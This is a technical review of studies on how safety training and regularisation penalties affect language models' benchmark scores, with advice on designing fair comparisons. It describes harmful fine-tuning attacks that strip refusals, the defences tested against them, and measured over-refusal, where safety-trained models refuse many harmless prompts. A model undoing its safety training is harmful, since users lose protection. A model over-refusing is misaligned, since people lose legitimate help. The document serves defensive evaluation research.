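The following results are for Llama-2-7B. The plain model had ordinary supervised fine-tuning at both stages. SST2 tests recognising sentiment, AG News tests sorting news by topic, and AlpacaEval tests following open-ended instructions. The harmful score is the share of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged, averaged over the four datasets.

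| | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.70 | 85.40 | 10.90 | 61.43 | 33.57 |
| Vaccine | 91.71 | 82.43 | 11.70 | 54.33 | 40.86 |
| Booster | 92.59 | 86.70 | 16.27 | 65.24 | 19.04 |
| Antibody | 93.55 | 87.30 | 15.07 | 58.10 | 7.04 |

Antibody scored higher than plain fine-tuning on three of the four tasks. It scored 3.3 points lower on AlpacaEval, but that is a difference of three or four prompts in a single run of 105. On GSM8K, it also scored 2.6 points higher with Qwen-2-7B and 0.7 points higher with Gemma-2-9B.

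Antibody has two other parts besides the flatness penalty. One gives less weight to suspicious examples while the model learns the customer's task, and the other trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update. Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The flatness penalty alone raised GSM8K accuracy from 10.90% to 16.00% and cut the harmful score on that dataset from 23.94 to 13.02. Adding the weighting lowered accuracy to 13.83%, and adding the refusal training raised it to 15.07%.

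It isn't clear why flattening the loss on harmful text would help with school maths. The full method also beat plain fine-tuning when the customer's data contained no harmful examples, at 15.83% against 12.23%, so ignoring bad data can't be the whole reason. Perhaps 20 epochs of safety training make a model worse at learning maths, and the penalty limits the damage. Running the same maths fine-tuning on the model from before the safety training would help to test this.

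Nguyen and colleagues reran two defences from 2024, Vaccine and Booster, for comparison. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal embeddings during safety training so that later harmful fine-tuning shifts them less. In these reruns it lowered scores by 1.0 points on SST2, 3.0 on AG News and 7.1 on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K it gained 0.8 points with Llama but lost about 2.4 with both Qwen and Gemma. Its average harmful score was also worse than that of plain fine-tuning, so it did not improve safety here. Booster, Antibody's close relative, lost 0.1 points on SST2 and gained on every other benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues developed a competing method and may not have found the best settings for either defence.

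Some defences degrade performance on purpose. Nguyen and colleagues describe CTRAP, which simulates a harmful update and trains the updated model to answer ordinary prompts with a repeated word such as "error". If somebody later fine-tunes the model on harmful data, its general ability is supposed to collapse. Benchmarks on the released model could look normal, and a customer who accidentally included harmful examples in their data might be the first to discover the collapse.

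### A study with general benchmarks

Nam, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, report general benchmark scores for the original, plain fine-tuned and regularised models. Their penalty works as follows:

1. Attach a small trainable add-on to the model, by default a low-rank one.
2. Move the add-on one step of length α in the direction that raises the training loss.
3. Run the same text through the model with and without the add-on, and record the internal activations at every layer.
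4. Add the average squared difference between the two sets of activations, times λ, to the loss.

For a small α, the difference is roughly α times the rate at which the activations change in the uphill direction. So the method penalises how strongly the model's internal state responds to a bad update. It is related to the parameter-gradient penalty, but it doesn't penalise the length of the gradient itself.

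In one study, researchers fine-tuned four models of 7 or 8 billion weights, either on GSM8K or on a mixed set of about 3,000 instructions. They tested the models on eleven benchmarks covering maths, knowledge, reasoning and helpfulness. In 32 comparisons with the plain models, the regularised models scored higher in 31 and tied in one.

The regularised models compare less favourably with the original models, scoring lower in nine of the 32 comparisons. The largest loss was 2.6 points, for Llama-2-7B on reasoning after training on the mixed instructions. The plain model lost 3.1 points in the same comparison.

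The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the same training matter most to a developer who is retraining a finished chat model.

| | Maths | Knowledge | Reasoning | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.5 | 74.0 | 81.0 | 69.9 |
| Plain fine-tuned model | 56.6 | 72.9 | 81.8 | 69.3 |
| Regularised model | 60.3 | 73.6 | 81.9 | 69.5 |

The model trained with the penalty scored 3.7 points higher in maths than the plain model, but comparison with the original model shows that the penalty prevented a loss rather than producing a gain. The paper's headline "16.8%" improvement on maths tasks is a relative change. The score for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 37.0 to 43.2, which is 6.2 points.

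Nam and colleagues tested safety in a separate experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmful examples for five steps. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 34.8% for the plain model and from 2.4% to 5.8% for the regularised one. The benchmark scores come from different models, which were trained on maths or mixed instructions. The experiments therefore show that the penalty can help a model resist harmful fine-tuning and that it can protect general abilities, but not that it did both in the same model.

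Raising α, the size of the uphill step, from 0.1 to 0.5 did serious damage to Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K. The knowledge score fell from 73.5 to 60.4 and the reasoning score from 65.6 to 54.1, both about twelve points below the original model. The maths score also fell, from 54.2 to 44.5, but was still well above the original model's 37.9, so a developer who compared the trained model with the original only on maths would have thought the training had succeeded.

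Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The maths score was 54.2 with λ at its usual value of 5, and 51.5 with no penalty. With λ at 0.1 it fell to 48.1, though a penalty fifty times weaker than usual should give nearly the same result as no penalty. If scores vary by three points from run to run, the 2.7-point gain at the usual setting could also be noise. The tables of benchmark scores include no measure of spread.

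In the same paper, Nam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with essentially sharpness-aware minimisation, which is closer to a parameter-gradient penalty. They also tried a simple penalty on the size of the activations.

| | Maths | Knowledge | Reasoning | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuned model | 51.5 | 73.3 | 65.1 | 44.1 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 53.3 | 73.3 | 65.5 | 44.0 |
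| Penalty on activation size | 53.1 | 72.2 | 63.6 | 43.4 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation raised the maths score by 1.8 points and lowered none of the other three scores by more than 0.1. This is the best evidence here on how a parameter-gradient penalty affects a language model's general abilities, but it comes from one model and one dataset. The penalty on activation size raised the maths score by almost as much but lowered the other three scores by 0.7 to 1.5 points. A gain on the trained task therefore doesn't rule out losses on other tasks, which is a problem for the results of Ackermann and colleagues.

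### Input-gradient penalties, from images to text

The clearest measured drop is in the ImageNet classifier of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, which became more robust but lost 6.4 points of ordinary accuracy. The trade-off was much worse with a stronger penalty. When they raised the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowered the weight on the ordinary loss to match, robustness rose by 0.9 points and ordinary accuracy fell by about another 1.5.

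Details of the set-up could affect accuracy more than the penalty strength did. The network with ReLU activations ended with 16.9% ordinary accuracy, against 60.3% for its counterpart with smooth activations. Accuracy could also drop sharply in smooth networks if the learning rate was too high early in training.

None of the three language-model studies used an input-gradient penalty, so they can neither confirm nor rule out a similar loss for text. The nearest thing in them is NEFTune, a 2023 method that Nam and colleagues ran for comparison, which adds a little random noise to the token embeddings during fine-tuning. The connection is easy to see in the one-weight model that predicts wx when the right answer is x. With noise of variance s added to the input, half the average squared error becomes

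(w − 1)²/2 + sw²/2

This equals the total with an input-gradient penalty of strength λ = s, though for a language model the two are only roughly equivalent.

NEFTune scored 0.2 to 3.3 points higher than plain fine-tuning on maths for all four models and both datasets. In the other categories it was never more than 0.7 points behind. This is mild evidence against the idea that making a model less sensitive to its input lowers maths scores first. But the noise was small, and the reported attacks worked by fine-tuning the model's weights instead of altering its prompts. The results don't show whether NEFTune gives any of the protection that the image classifiers lost six points to gain.

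Nam and colleagues also asked their GSM8K-trained models the same questions with five wordings of the prompt. The standard deviation of accuracy across wordings was 92.1% lower for the model trained with their penalty than for the one trained without a penalty. That is useful, but a reworded prompt should get the same answer, so the test can't show whether the model still responds to a changed digit or an added "not".

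### Whether any loss is common

These studies don't establish a common loss from gradient penalties in language models. At the strengths the researchers chose, penalised models followed a required format slightly less well than plainly fine-tuned ones and lost on a few AlpacaEval prompts. No second study has found either loss. The six-point loss on ImageNet is large and well measured, but it comes from a different kind of penalty on a different kind of model.

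Overly strong settings lowered scores in all three studies that report a range of settings: those on Pythia summarisation, Llama-3.1-8B (where the uphill steps were too large) and ImageNet classifiers. Scores fell by between 1.5 and about 13 points. A developer can therefore expect scores to fall at some strength, but can't use these results to predict that strength for another model.

The evidence for gains is stronger. Parameter-gradient penalties and closely related methods usually outperformed plain fine-tuning when the test matched the training task. Much of the gain seems to come from preventing damage from plain fine-tuning, such as reward hacking or forgetting, so it may be small where plain fine-tuning already works well.

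The results above leave most abilities untested, including coding, long documents, tool use, languages other than English and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The largest model tested had 9 billion weights. None of the results come from a language model that was safety-trained with a gradient penalty and then tested on a broad set of general benchmarks, which is the case a developer would most want to know about.

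## Losses measured after other safety-motivated training

Broad benchmark results exist for models that went through other kinds of safety training, such as fine-tuning on refusals or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. None of these methods uses a gradient penalty, so the results can't show what effect a penalty has. They can still help developers choose which benchmarks to run, because a developer who adds a penalty is usually also training on refusals or preferences and could see similar losses.

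### Reasoning after refusal training

The largest losses occur in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, examined a two-stage recipe that trains a model first to reason and then to refuse harmful requests. They downloaded models already trained to reason and ran only the second stage themselves, updating all the weights over five passes through 1,000 safety examples.

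The two safety datasets compared were DirectRefusal and SafeChain. DirectRefusal gives every harmful question the same short piece of thinking, followed by an immediate refusal. SafeChain has long chains of thought written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, a reasoning model derived from Qwen-32B-Instruct. AIME24 and MATH500 contain competition maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

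| | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut the reasoning average by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse on every test than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average by 7.1 points and only halved the harmful score. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point drop there amounts to three problems, while DirectRefusal's drop on MATH500 amounts to 214 of the 500 problems.

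Huang and colleagues gave two other reasoning models of the same size the same training and tested them on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of DeepSeek's model by only one point, or two questions, but lowered the other model, LIMO, by 8.1 points. LIMO's harmful score also rose slightly after SafeChain, from 29.5 to 30.5, so its loss in reasoning brought no gain in safety, unlike the trade-off the researchers describe between the two.

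### A possible cause

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspect that the damage comes from training a model on text it would not have written itself. They have the target model restate each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words, then run the same training on the restated examples. If a restatement is too long or starts commenting on the task, they keep the original text.

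The method was tested on s1.1-7B with DirectRefusal and two other safety datasets. The scores below are averages over GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8.

| Safety dataset | After training on the original text | After training on the restated text | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
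| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |

The restated data kept nearly all of the safety gain. On three sets of harmful prompts, at least 96.3% of responses were safe, compared with 38.3% before safety training. On the larger s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered a similar average from 68.4 to 47.0, while the average was 60.1 with the restated version.

Xie and colleagues also trained the 7B model with a low-rank adapter. With the restated data, it averaged 59.2 on reasoning and 98.7% of its responses were safe, so there was no overall loss. With the original data, reasoning stayed at 58.0, but safety also stayed at 38.3%. The safety training didn't work in that run, so the reasoning score doesn't show that a model can be made safer without a loss.

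The evidence for the recovery is stronger than the evidence for its cause. As the researchers added more of the original DirectRefusal examples, the model's answers to maths problems became less like those it gave before safety training, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. But a model that gets more problems wrong will write different answers whatever caused the errors. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the data directly. With 600 examples in every run, raising the share of restated examples from 0% to 100% increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. However, restating the examples also replaces a fixed template with more varied text, which could explain some of the improvement.

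The model may have lost some points by failing to give readable answers rather than by reasoning less well. After training on R1-ACT, it scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score about 10% because most questions have ten options. Scoring below chance suggests that the model often gave no readable answer, perhaps because it refused or ran past the 5,000-token limit. After DirectRefusal training, it answered only 49.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, down from 100%.

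The size of the loss also varies between papers. Both teams trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of epochs. GPQA scores fell by 23 points in one paper and 25 in the other, but MATH500 scores fell by 43 points in Huang and colleagues' run and only 18 in Xie and colleagues'. These results give developers a reason to test maths performance, but not a reliable estimate of how much it will fall.

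### Averages that hide a loss of knowledge

Preference training had much smaller effects in Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*. Their method, ABS-Align, is meant to keep a model safe even if an attacker switches off the small set of neurons on which its refusals depend:

1. Run matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the model, and find the neurons whose activations differ most.
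2. Train the model to prefer safe answers to harmful ones, switching off another fifth of those neurons every 200 steps, so that other parts of the model have to take over.
3. Switch all the neurons back on when training ends.

The table shows the change in points on five benchmarks, and averages calculated from those figures. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, WinoGrande and HellaSwag test common sense, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people may answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions.

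| Model | ARC | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average | Average without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.00 | −1.50 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +9.14 | +0.7 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.67 | +3.00 | +2.32 | −0.37 | +14.26 | +3.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.60 | +1.03 | −2.02 | −3.15 | +13.78 | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.09 | −0.79 | −1.18 | +0.69 | +11.75 | +2.1 | −0.3 |

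The average rose for all four models, although MMLU fell for three of them. Without TruthfulQA, three of the four averages fall. Safety training often rewards honest and cautious answers, so a gain on TruthfulQA is close to what the developer was training for and shouldn't cancel out a loss of knowledge. The results include no measure of spread, and the changes of less than a point may be noise.

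For Gemma, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also ran the preference training without switching off any neurons, the equivalent of plain fine-tuning. The resulting model lost 0.39 points on WinoGrande, compared with 1.50 for the full method. Switching off neurons may account for most of the 1.50-point loss, though the difference between the two runs is only about 14 questions. They don't report MMLU for this run, so the source of the 1.77-point MMLU drop is unknown.

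They also tested Deep Refusal, an earlier defence, on Llama-3-8B. It raised the WinoGrande score by five points and the HellaSwag score by nearly eight, but the model refused 48 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with five before the training. Multiple-choice tests usually compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so the model can't refuse and over-refusal doesn't show up in the score. With ABS-Align, over-refusal stayed between 1% and 4% for all four models.

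### Maths can fall while knowledge holds

A bigger gap between two benchmarks appears in Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, who built a way to adjust the effect of preference training after it has finished. They copy the model's bottom layer, insert the copy below the original layers and train only the copy, using data that favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then processes each text twice, once with the trained layer and once without it, and combines the two scores for every possible next token:

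combined score = λ × score with the trained layer + (1 − λ) × score without it

Setting λ to 0 gives the model from before preference training, and setting it to 1 gives the trained model. Higher values exaggerate the effect of training. If training raised a token's score from 1 to 3, setting λ to 2 raises it to 5. Zhu and colleagues show that changing λ approximates changing the strength of the KL penalty, so λ = 2 roughly corresponds to a model trained with half the penalty. Their results therefore indicate roughly how other abilities change as the KL penalty weakens. CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU.

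| Model | λ | MMLU | CMMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 71.39 | 81.84 | 82.22 | 56.37 |
| | 1 | 70.37 | 81.28 | 72.71 | 58.44 |
| | 2 | 69.31 | 80.49 | 65.50 | 61.05 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0 | 59.78 | 47.56 | 57.01 | 54.29 |
| | 1 | 59.91 | 47.86 | 60.65 | 56.90 |
| | 2 | 60.01 | 48.04 | 54.74 | 61.07 |

As λ went from 0 to 2, Qwen lost 16.7 points on GSM8K but only 2.1 on MMLU, so a developer who reran only MMLU would have missed nearly all of the damage. The result at λ = 2 overstates the effect of the training itself, but Qwen had already lost 9.5 points on GSM8K at λ = 1. Llama's GSM8K score instead rose by 3.6 points at λ = 1, then fell to 2.3 points below its starting level at λ = 2.

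Small errors can add up over a long solution, which may be why results on the two tests differ. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and training lowers that to 97%. Accuracy on one-step questions falls by two points, but accuracy on ten-step problems falls from 0.99¹⁰ to 0.97¹⁰, or from about 90% to 74%, if errors are independent and any one of them makes the answer wrong. Alternatively, the preference-trained model may have laid out its answers differently, causing the marking software to miss some correct ones. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would help to distinguish these explanations.

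Qwen2.5-7B also got worse at continuing a conversation. On MT-Bench, where a language model marks replies out of ten, its score for the first reply rose from 7.43 at λ = 0 to 8.51 at λ = 2, while its score for the second fell from 7.01 to 5.58. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the preference data, which contains only single exchanges, but that can't be the whole explanation, because full fine-tuning on the same data raised the second score to 7.80.

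### Common sense after a change to pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. Adding these documents throughout pretraining cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% in scenarios with two possible actions. The researchers then gave every model the same fine-tuning and ran seven benchmarks, including PIQA (common sense about physical objects), PopQA (recall of facts) and CUTE (handling of individual letters).

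| When they added the documents | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49 |
| Throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 10 | 31 | 45 |
| Roughly the last tenth of training | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 62 | 11 | 32 | 47 |
| A short extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 10 | 32 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues describe the two-to-four-point drop in the average as a minimal safety tax, but some individual drops are much larger. Adding the documents throughout training lowered scores by 11 points on both ARC Easy and PIQA. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing scores 50%, and the model fell from 16 points above that to five. The researchers also describe MMLU as largely stable, but it fell six points in both models that had the documents added late.

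They suggest two explanations. The first is that the ordinary training text came from a collection whose makers had tuned it on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so mixing in any other text might lower scores on those benchmarks. The second is that the model trained on the documents throughout also received its training data in a different order. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat with other random seeds, so they can't say how much scores vary by chance.

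The tuning explanation fits the results fairly well, because no model lost more than two points on the other three benchmarks. If it is right, the losses come from adding untuned text rather than from its safety content. Tice and colleagues trained a model on the same amount of text about misbehaving AI systems, which would be a useful control, but they leave it out of this comparison.

### A KL penalty with little reported loss

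Of the teams here, only Goel and colleagues use one of the four penalties, and they report little loss in benchmark performance. For riskier batches, they increase the weight on the KL penalty and reduce the weight on the ordinary training loss by the same amount. They compute the risk score either with a simple classifier applied to the model's activations before it answers or with another language model that rates the answers.

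After harmful fine-tuning, the attack success rate was between 1.7% and 9.1% with the penalty and above 96% without it. Goel and colleagues report that usefulness on GSM8K and Alpaca, a set of general instructions, remained competitive. They argue that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from applying the same penalty to every example.

"Competitive" performance could still be somewhat worse than the original model's, and the two tests cover neither broad factual knowledge nor common sense. The weighting might also cause a loss, because the model learns less from any harmless batch that gets a high risk score. Harmless questions about medicines or computer security seem likely to get such scores, so they are worth including in a test of this method.

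### Which losses recur

The table compares the changes in points for each ability. It shows Zhu and colleagues' models at λ = 1 and includes the instruction-following result from Sun and colleagues' safety training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Ability | Measured changes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | MATH500: −4 to −43 (Huang and colleagues), −27 to −71 (Xie and colleagues, 7B model, original data); GSM8K: −9.5 and +3.6 (Zhu and colleagues), −5 to +2 (Tice and colleagues) | Large losses in three studies |
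| Factual knowledge | MMLU: −3.2 to +0.7 (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko), −1.0 and +0.1 (Zhu and colleagues), −2 to −6 (Tice and colleagues) | Mostly small losses in three studies |
| Common sense | WinoGrande and HellaSwag: −2.3 to +3.0 (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko); PIQA: −3 to −11 (Tice and colleagues) | Large loss in one study |
| Instruction following | IFEval: −12.4 (Sun and colleagues), −1 to 0 (Tice and colleagues) | Large loss in one study |
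| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA: +9.1 to +14.3 (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko), +2.1 and +2.6 (Zhu and colleagues) | Gains for all six models |
| Code | None | Untested |

Multi-step reasoning is the best candidate to test first, but the three studies with large losses are not fully independent. Two of them, by Huang and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, share an author, a safety dataset and a family of models. Every model with a large loss was a Qwen model or derived from one, while the one Llama model tested on maths improved at λ = 1. Qwen models may be unusually fragile, or they may have lost more because they started with more mathematical ability.

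The knowledge losses are smaller but appear in a wider range of models. MMLU scores fell in seven of nine comparisons, including some with models from Google, Meta and Alibaba and some with models that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch. The large drops in common sense and instruction following each come from one study, and other results for the same abilities show little change.

None of these studies reports a coding benchmark. Coding ability might fall in the same way, since a program, like a maths solution, can fail because of one wrong step. A developer would have to measure coding ability separately to know.

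## Choosing the models to compare and the benchmarks to run

To measure how a regularisation penalty affects a model, a developer has to train at least one other model purely for comparison, fine-tuned without the penalty.

### The three-model comparison

In this invented example, a benchmark has 2,000 questions and the models score as follows.

| Model | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,400 | 70.0% |
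| Plain fine-tuned | 1,370 | 68.5% |
| Regularised | 1,340 | 67.0% |

The total loss splits into two parts:

original − regularised = (original − plain) + (plain − regularised)

3.0 = 1.5 + 1.5

So the score fell 1.5 points with fine-tuning and another 1.5 with the penalty. Removing the penalty would recover only 30 of the 60 lost answers, though a developer who had only the first and last rows might blame it for all 60.

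The two parts can also have opposite signs. In a preliminary test, the researchers who introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as malice, fine-tuned a model on correct medical advice with and without "preventative steering". This regularising method adds the vector for a bad trait to the activations during training so that the weights don't have to move towards the trait. The original model scored 72.4 on MMLU, the plain fine-tuned model 68.8 and the steered model 72.3. Plain fine-tuning therefore lowered the score by 3.6 points and steering prevented 3.5 points of that loss, which a comparison of only the original and steered models would miss. Both trained models gave mistaken medical answers 4% of the time, down from 12%, so steering did not preserve the MMLU score by preventing the model from learning.

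That was one informal test, and the 3.5-point rescue may not be typical. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from the same project, describes a sweep of steering strengths on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which MMLU barely changed after training on harmless medical data.

Comparing only with the original model can also hide a large loss. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and then applied SafeLoRA, which projects some of the weight changes onto directions associated with safety. SafeLoRA is a correction after training rather than a penalty. The original model scored 45.94%, the plain fine-tuned model 68.46% and the safest SafeLoRA version 49.73%. The safest version beat the original by almost four points but lost nearly 19 of the 22.5 points that fine-tuning had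 added.

The plain model is also needed to judge the benefits of regularisation. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) used a penalty to make a model's token choices less sensitive to rounding errors. Fine-tuning without the penalty already cut the number of changed tokens by 22%, so they measured the penalty's effect against the plain model. A comparison with the original model would have included that 22% in the penalty's measured effect.

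### Several strengths and at least three seeds

The comparison needs more than one regularised model, because testing a single penalty strength can't show whether the drop in benchmark performance grows with the penalty. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty penalised a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model whenever its two highest-scoring tokens were closer together than a chosen margin. They kept the penalty strength at 1 and widened the margin, which also increases the penalty. GSM8K accuracy was 35.94% without the penalty and 34.65%, 33.51% and 33.06% at margins of 0.375, 0.75 and 1.5. A steady decline like this is harder to attribute to chance than one low score.

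Three nonzero regularisation strengths are a reasonable minimum: the one the developer hopes to release, one several times weaker and one several times stronger. The weakest also helps check the experiment, since a model trained with it should score almost the same as the plain model. Nam and colleagues' results failed this check on maths, where the two models' scores were not that close.

Each retrained version also needs at least three training seeds. A seed is a number that determines the software's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. With only one seed, a developer can't tell whether a 1.5-point difference comes from the penalty or from how the data was shuffled. The plain and regularised runs should use the same seeds, so that each regularised run can be compared with a plain run trained on the same examples in the same order.

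With three strengths, this comes to nine regularised runs and three plain ones. Adding the original model makes 13 models to score. The original needs no training seeds because it has only one set of weights.

### Giving the plain model a fair chance

The plain and regularised runs should differ only in the penalty, with the same data, number of steps, batch size, warm-up and trainable weights. Because a parameter-gradient penalty makes each step slower, the developer should match the runs by number of steps rather than computing time, and report the extra time separately.

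The learning rate is harder to set, because the best value can depend on the penalty. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine newer variants. On maths with Qwen3-0.6B, the best learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten, but when each method used its best rate, all ten scored within 0.84 percentage points of one another. The variants that started with sharper curvature generally needed lower rates.

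By this logic a parameter-gradient penalty should also need a lower rate, but Ackermann and colleagues' penalised maths runs ended up with a higher one. A developer therefore has to tune the rate for each version instead of working it out from theory.

Researchers often report LoRA results at a fixed learning rate, as Lee and colleagues found in 46 of the 64 earlier papers they looked at.

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) measured how much an untuned baseline can exaggerate the benefit of a new regulariser. The study compared constant weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, with a version that weakens as the learning rate falls. At one shared decay setting, the newer version was ahead by 0.035 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Tuning each method separately cut the lead by more than 90%, to 0.0026. The shared setting was too strong for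 both methods but hurt constant decay more.

The remaining lead seems real, because the newer version won in all four pairs of runs with matching seeds. The share of the lead that remained after tuning also grew with model size, from about 10% to 21% in a simpler analysis. These were tiny models trained from scratch, with at most 15 million weights active at a time, so the 90% figure won't apply to fine-tuning a large model.

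A badly tuned plain model makes the penalty look less harmful than it is. If the plain model in the invented example had a poor learning rate and scored 67.0% instead of 68.5%, it would tie with the regularised model, and the developer would conclude that the penalty did no harm. If the regularised model is the badly tuned one, the penalty looks more harmful than it is, and the developer may reject a harmless penalty.

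A fair procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a range of learning rates and try all of them on both versions, with one seed.
2. Pick the best rate for each version by the same rule, using questions set aside for tuning.
3. If the best rate is at the end of the range, extend the range and repeat.
4. Retrain both versions at their chosen rates with all the seeds.
5. If the chosen rates differ, also train the plain version at the regularised version's rate, to see how much of the gap comes from the learning rate alone.

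The rule in step 2 can affect the results more than the method under test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues selected their SafeLoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. The version with the fewest harmful answers scored 49.73% on GSM8K and gave harmful answers 2.50% of the time. The most accurate version scored 67.78% and gave harmful answers 3.18% of the time, less than half the plain model's 6.93%. The safest version's 19-point loss therefore came mostly from choosing settings for safety alone. They argue for setting a capability target first and comparing safety methods at that level. A developer could do the same with a penalty, for instance by requiring a certain accuracy on the fine-tuning task and choosing the safest penalty strength that reaches it.

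### Choosing the benchmarks

Each ability at risk needs its own benchmark. The *Follow-up experiments* taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model invent more answers to other questions. Preventative steering strong enough to undo that side effect did not lower the MMLU score, but it reduced accuracy on the new facts to 79%, a 14-point loss that testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed.

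A sensible starting set is unseen questions from the fine-tuning task, multi-step maths, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding. If the regulariser penalises input gradients, the developer should add pairs of questions that differ in one digit or one negation. The developer should also run refusal tests, but keep their scores out of the average for the other benchmarks because they measure something different.

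The original model's score should be well away from both ends of the benchmark's scale. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured 0.0% for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model on two years of the AIME competition, so no regularisation penalty could have lowered its score there. On multiple-choice tests, the bottom of the scale is the score expected from guessing.

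In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' run of ARC, the original Llama-3.2-1B scored 19.28%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing on questions that typically have four options. Its score rose to 68.64% after fine-tuning, but some of that rise probably came from learning the answer format, which could hide a loss of scientific knowledge.

When a model scores near the top of a benchmark, most questions are so easy for it that it would still get them right if fine-tuning weakened it. As a rule of thumb, a reasonable target is a benchmark on which the original model scores between about 30% and 80%. Benchmarks also move out of this range quickly. The best pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

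The number of questions limits how small a loss the test can detect. On the 30 questions of AIME'24, the 1.5-point losses in the invented example would be less than half a question. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no loss of accuracy on 160 GSM8K questions. On the full set of 1,319, the largest margin lowered accuracy by 2.88 points. A loss of that size is 38 questions out of 1,319 but only four or five out of 160, which is easy to miss.

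Developers should keep at least one benchmark suite out of all tuning. A developer who tries six penalty strengths and keeps the one with the best MMLU score has partly selected for luck on MMLU. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared models' results on AIME'24, a popular target for model developers, with their results on the newer AIME'25. LIMR, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% on AIME'24, ten points above its base model, but only 7.8% on AIME'25, 0.9 points below its base model. These tests are very small, but several other models showed the same pattern. The developer should choose the held-out suite at the start and score it once, after settling the penalty strength and learning rate.

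### Benchmarks with known defects

Sound coding benchmarks can be hard to find. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. The model gets a description of a bug and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI (2026), in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, audited 138 of the problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, at least 59.4% had serious flaws, and 35.5% had tests that required details missing from the description. One problem, for example, could be passed only by a solution containing a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't give.

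The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems during training. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce either the official fix or exact wording from some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

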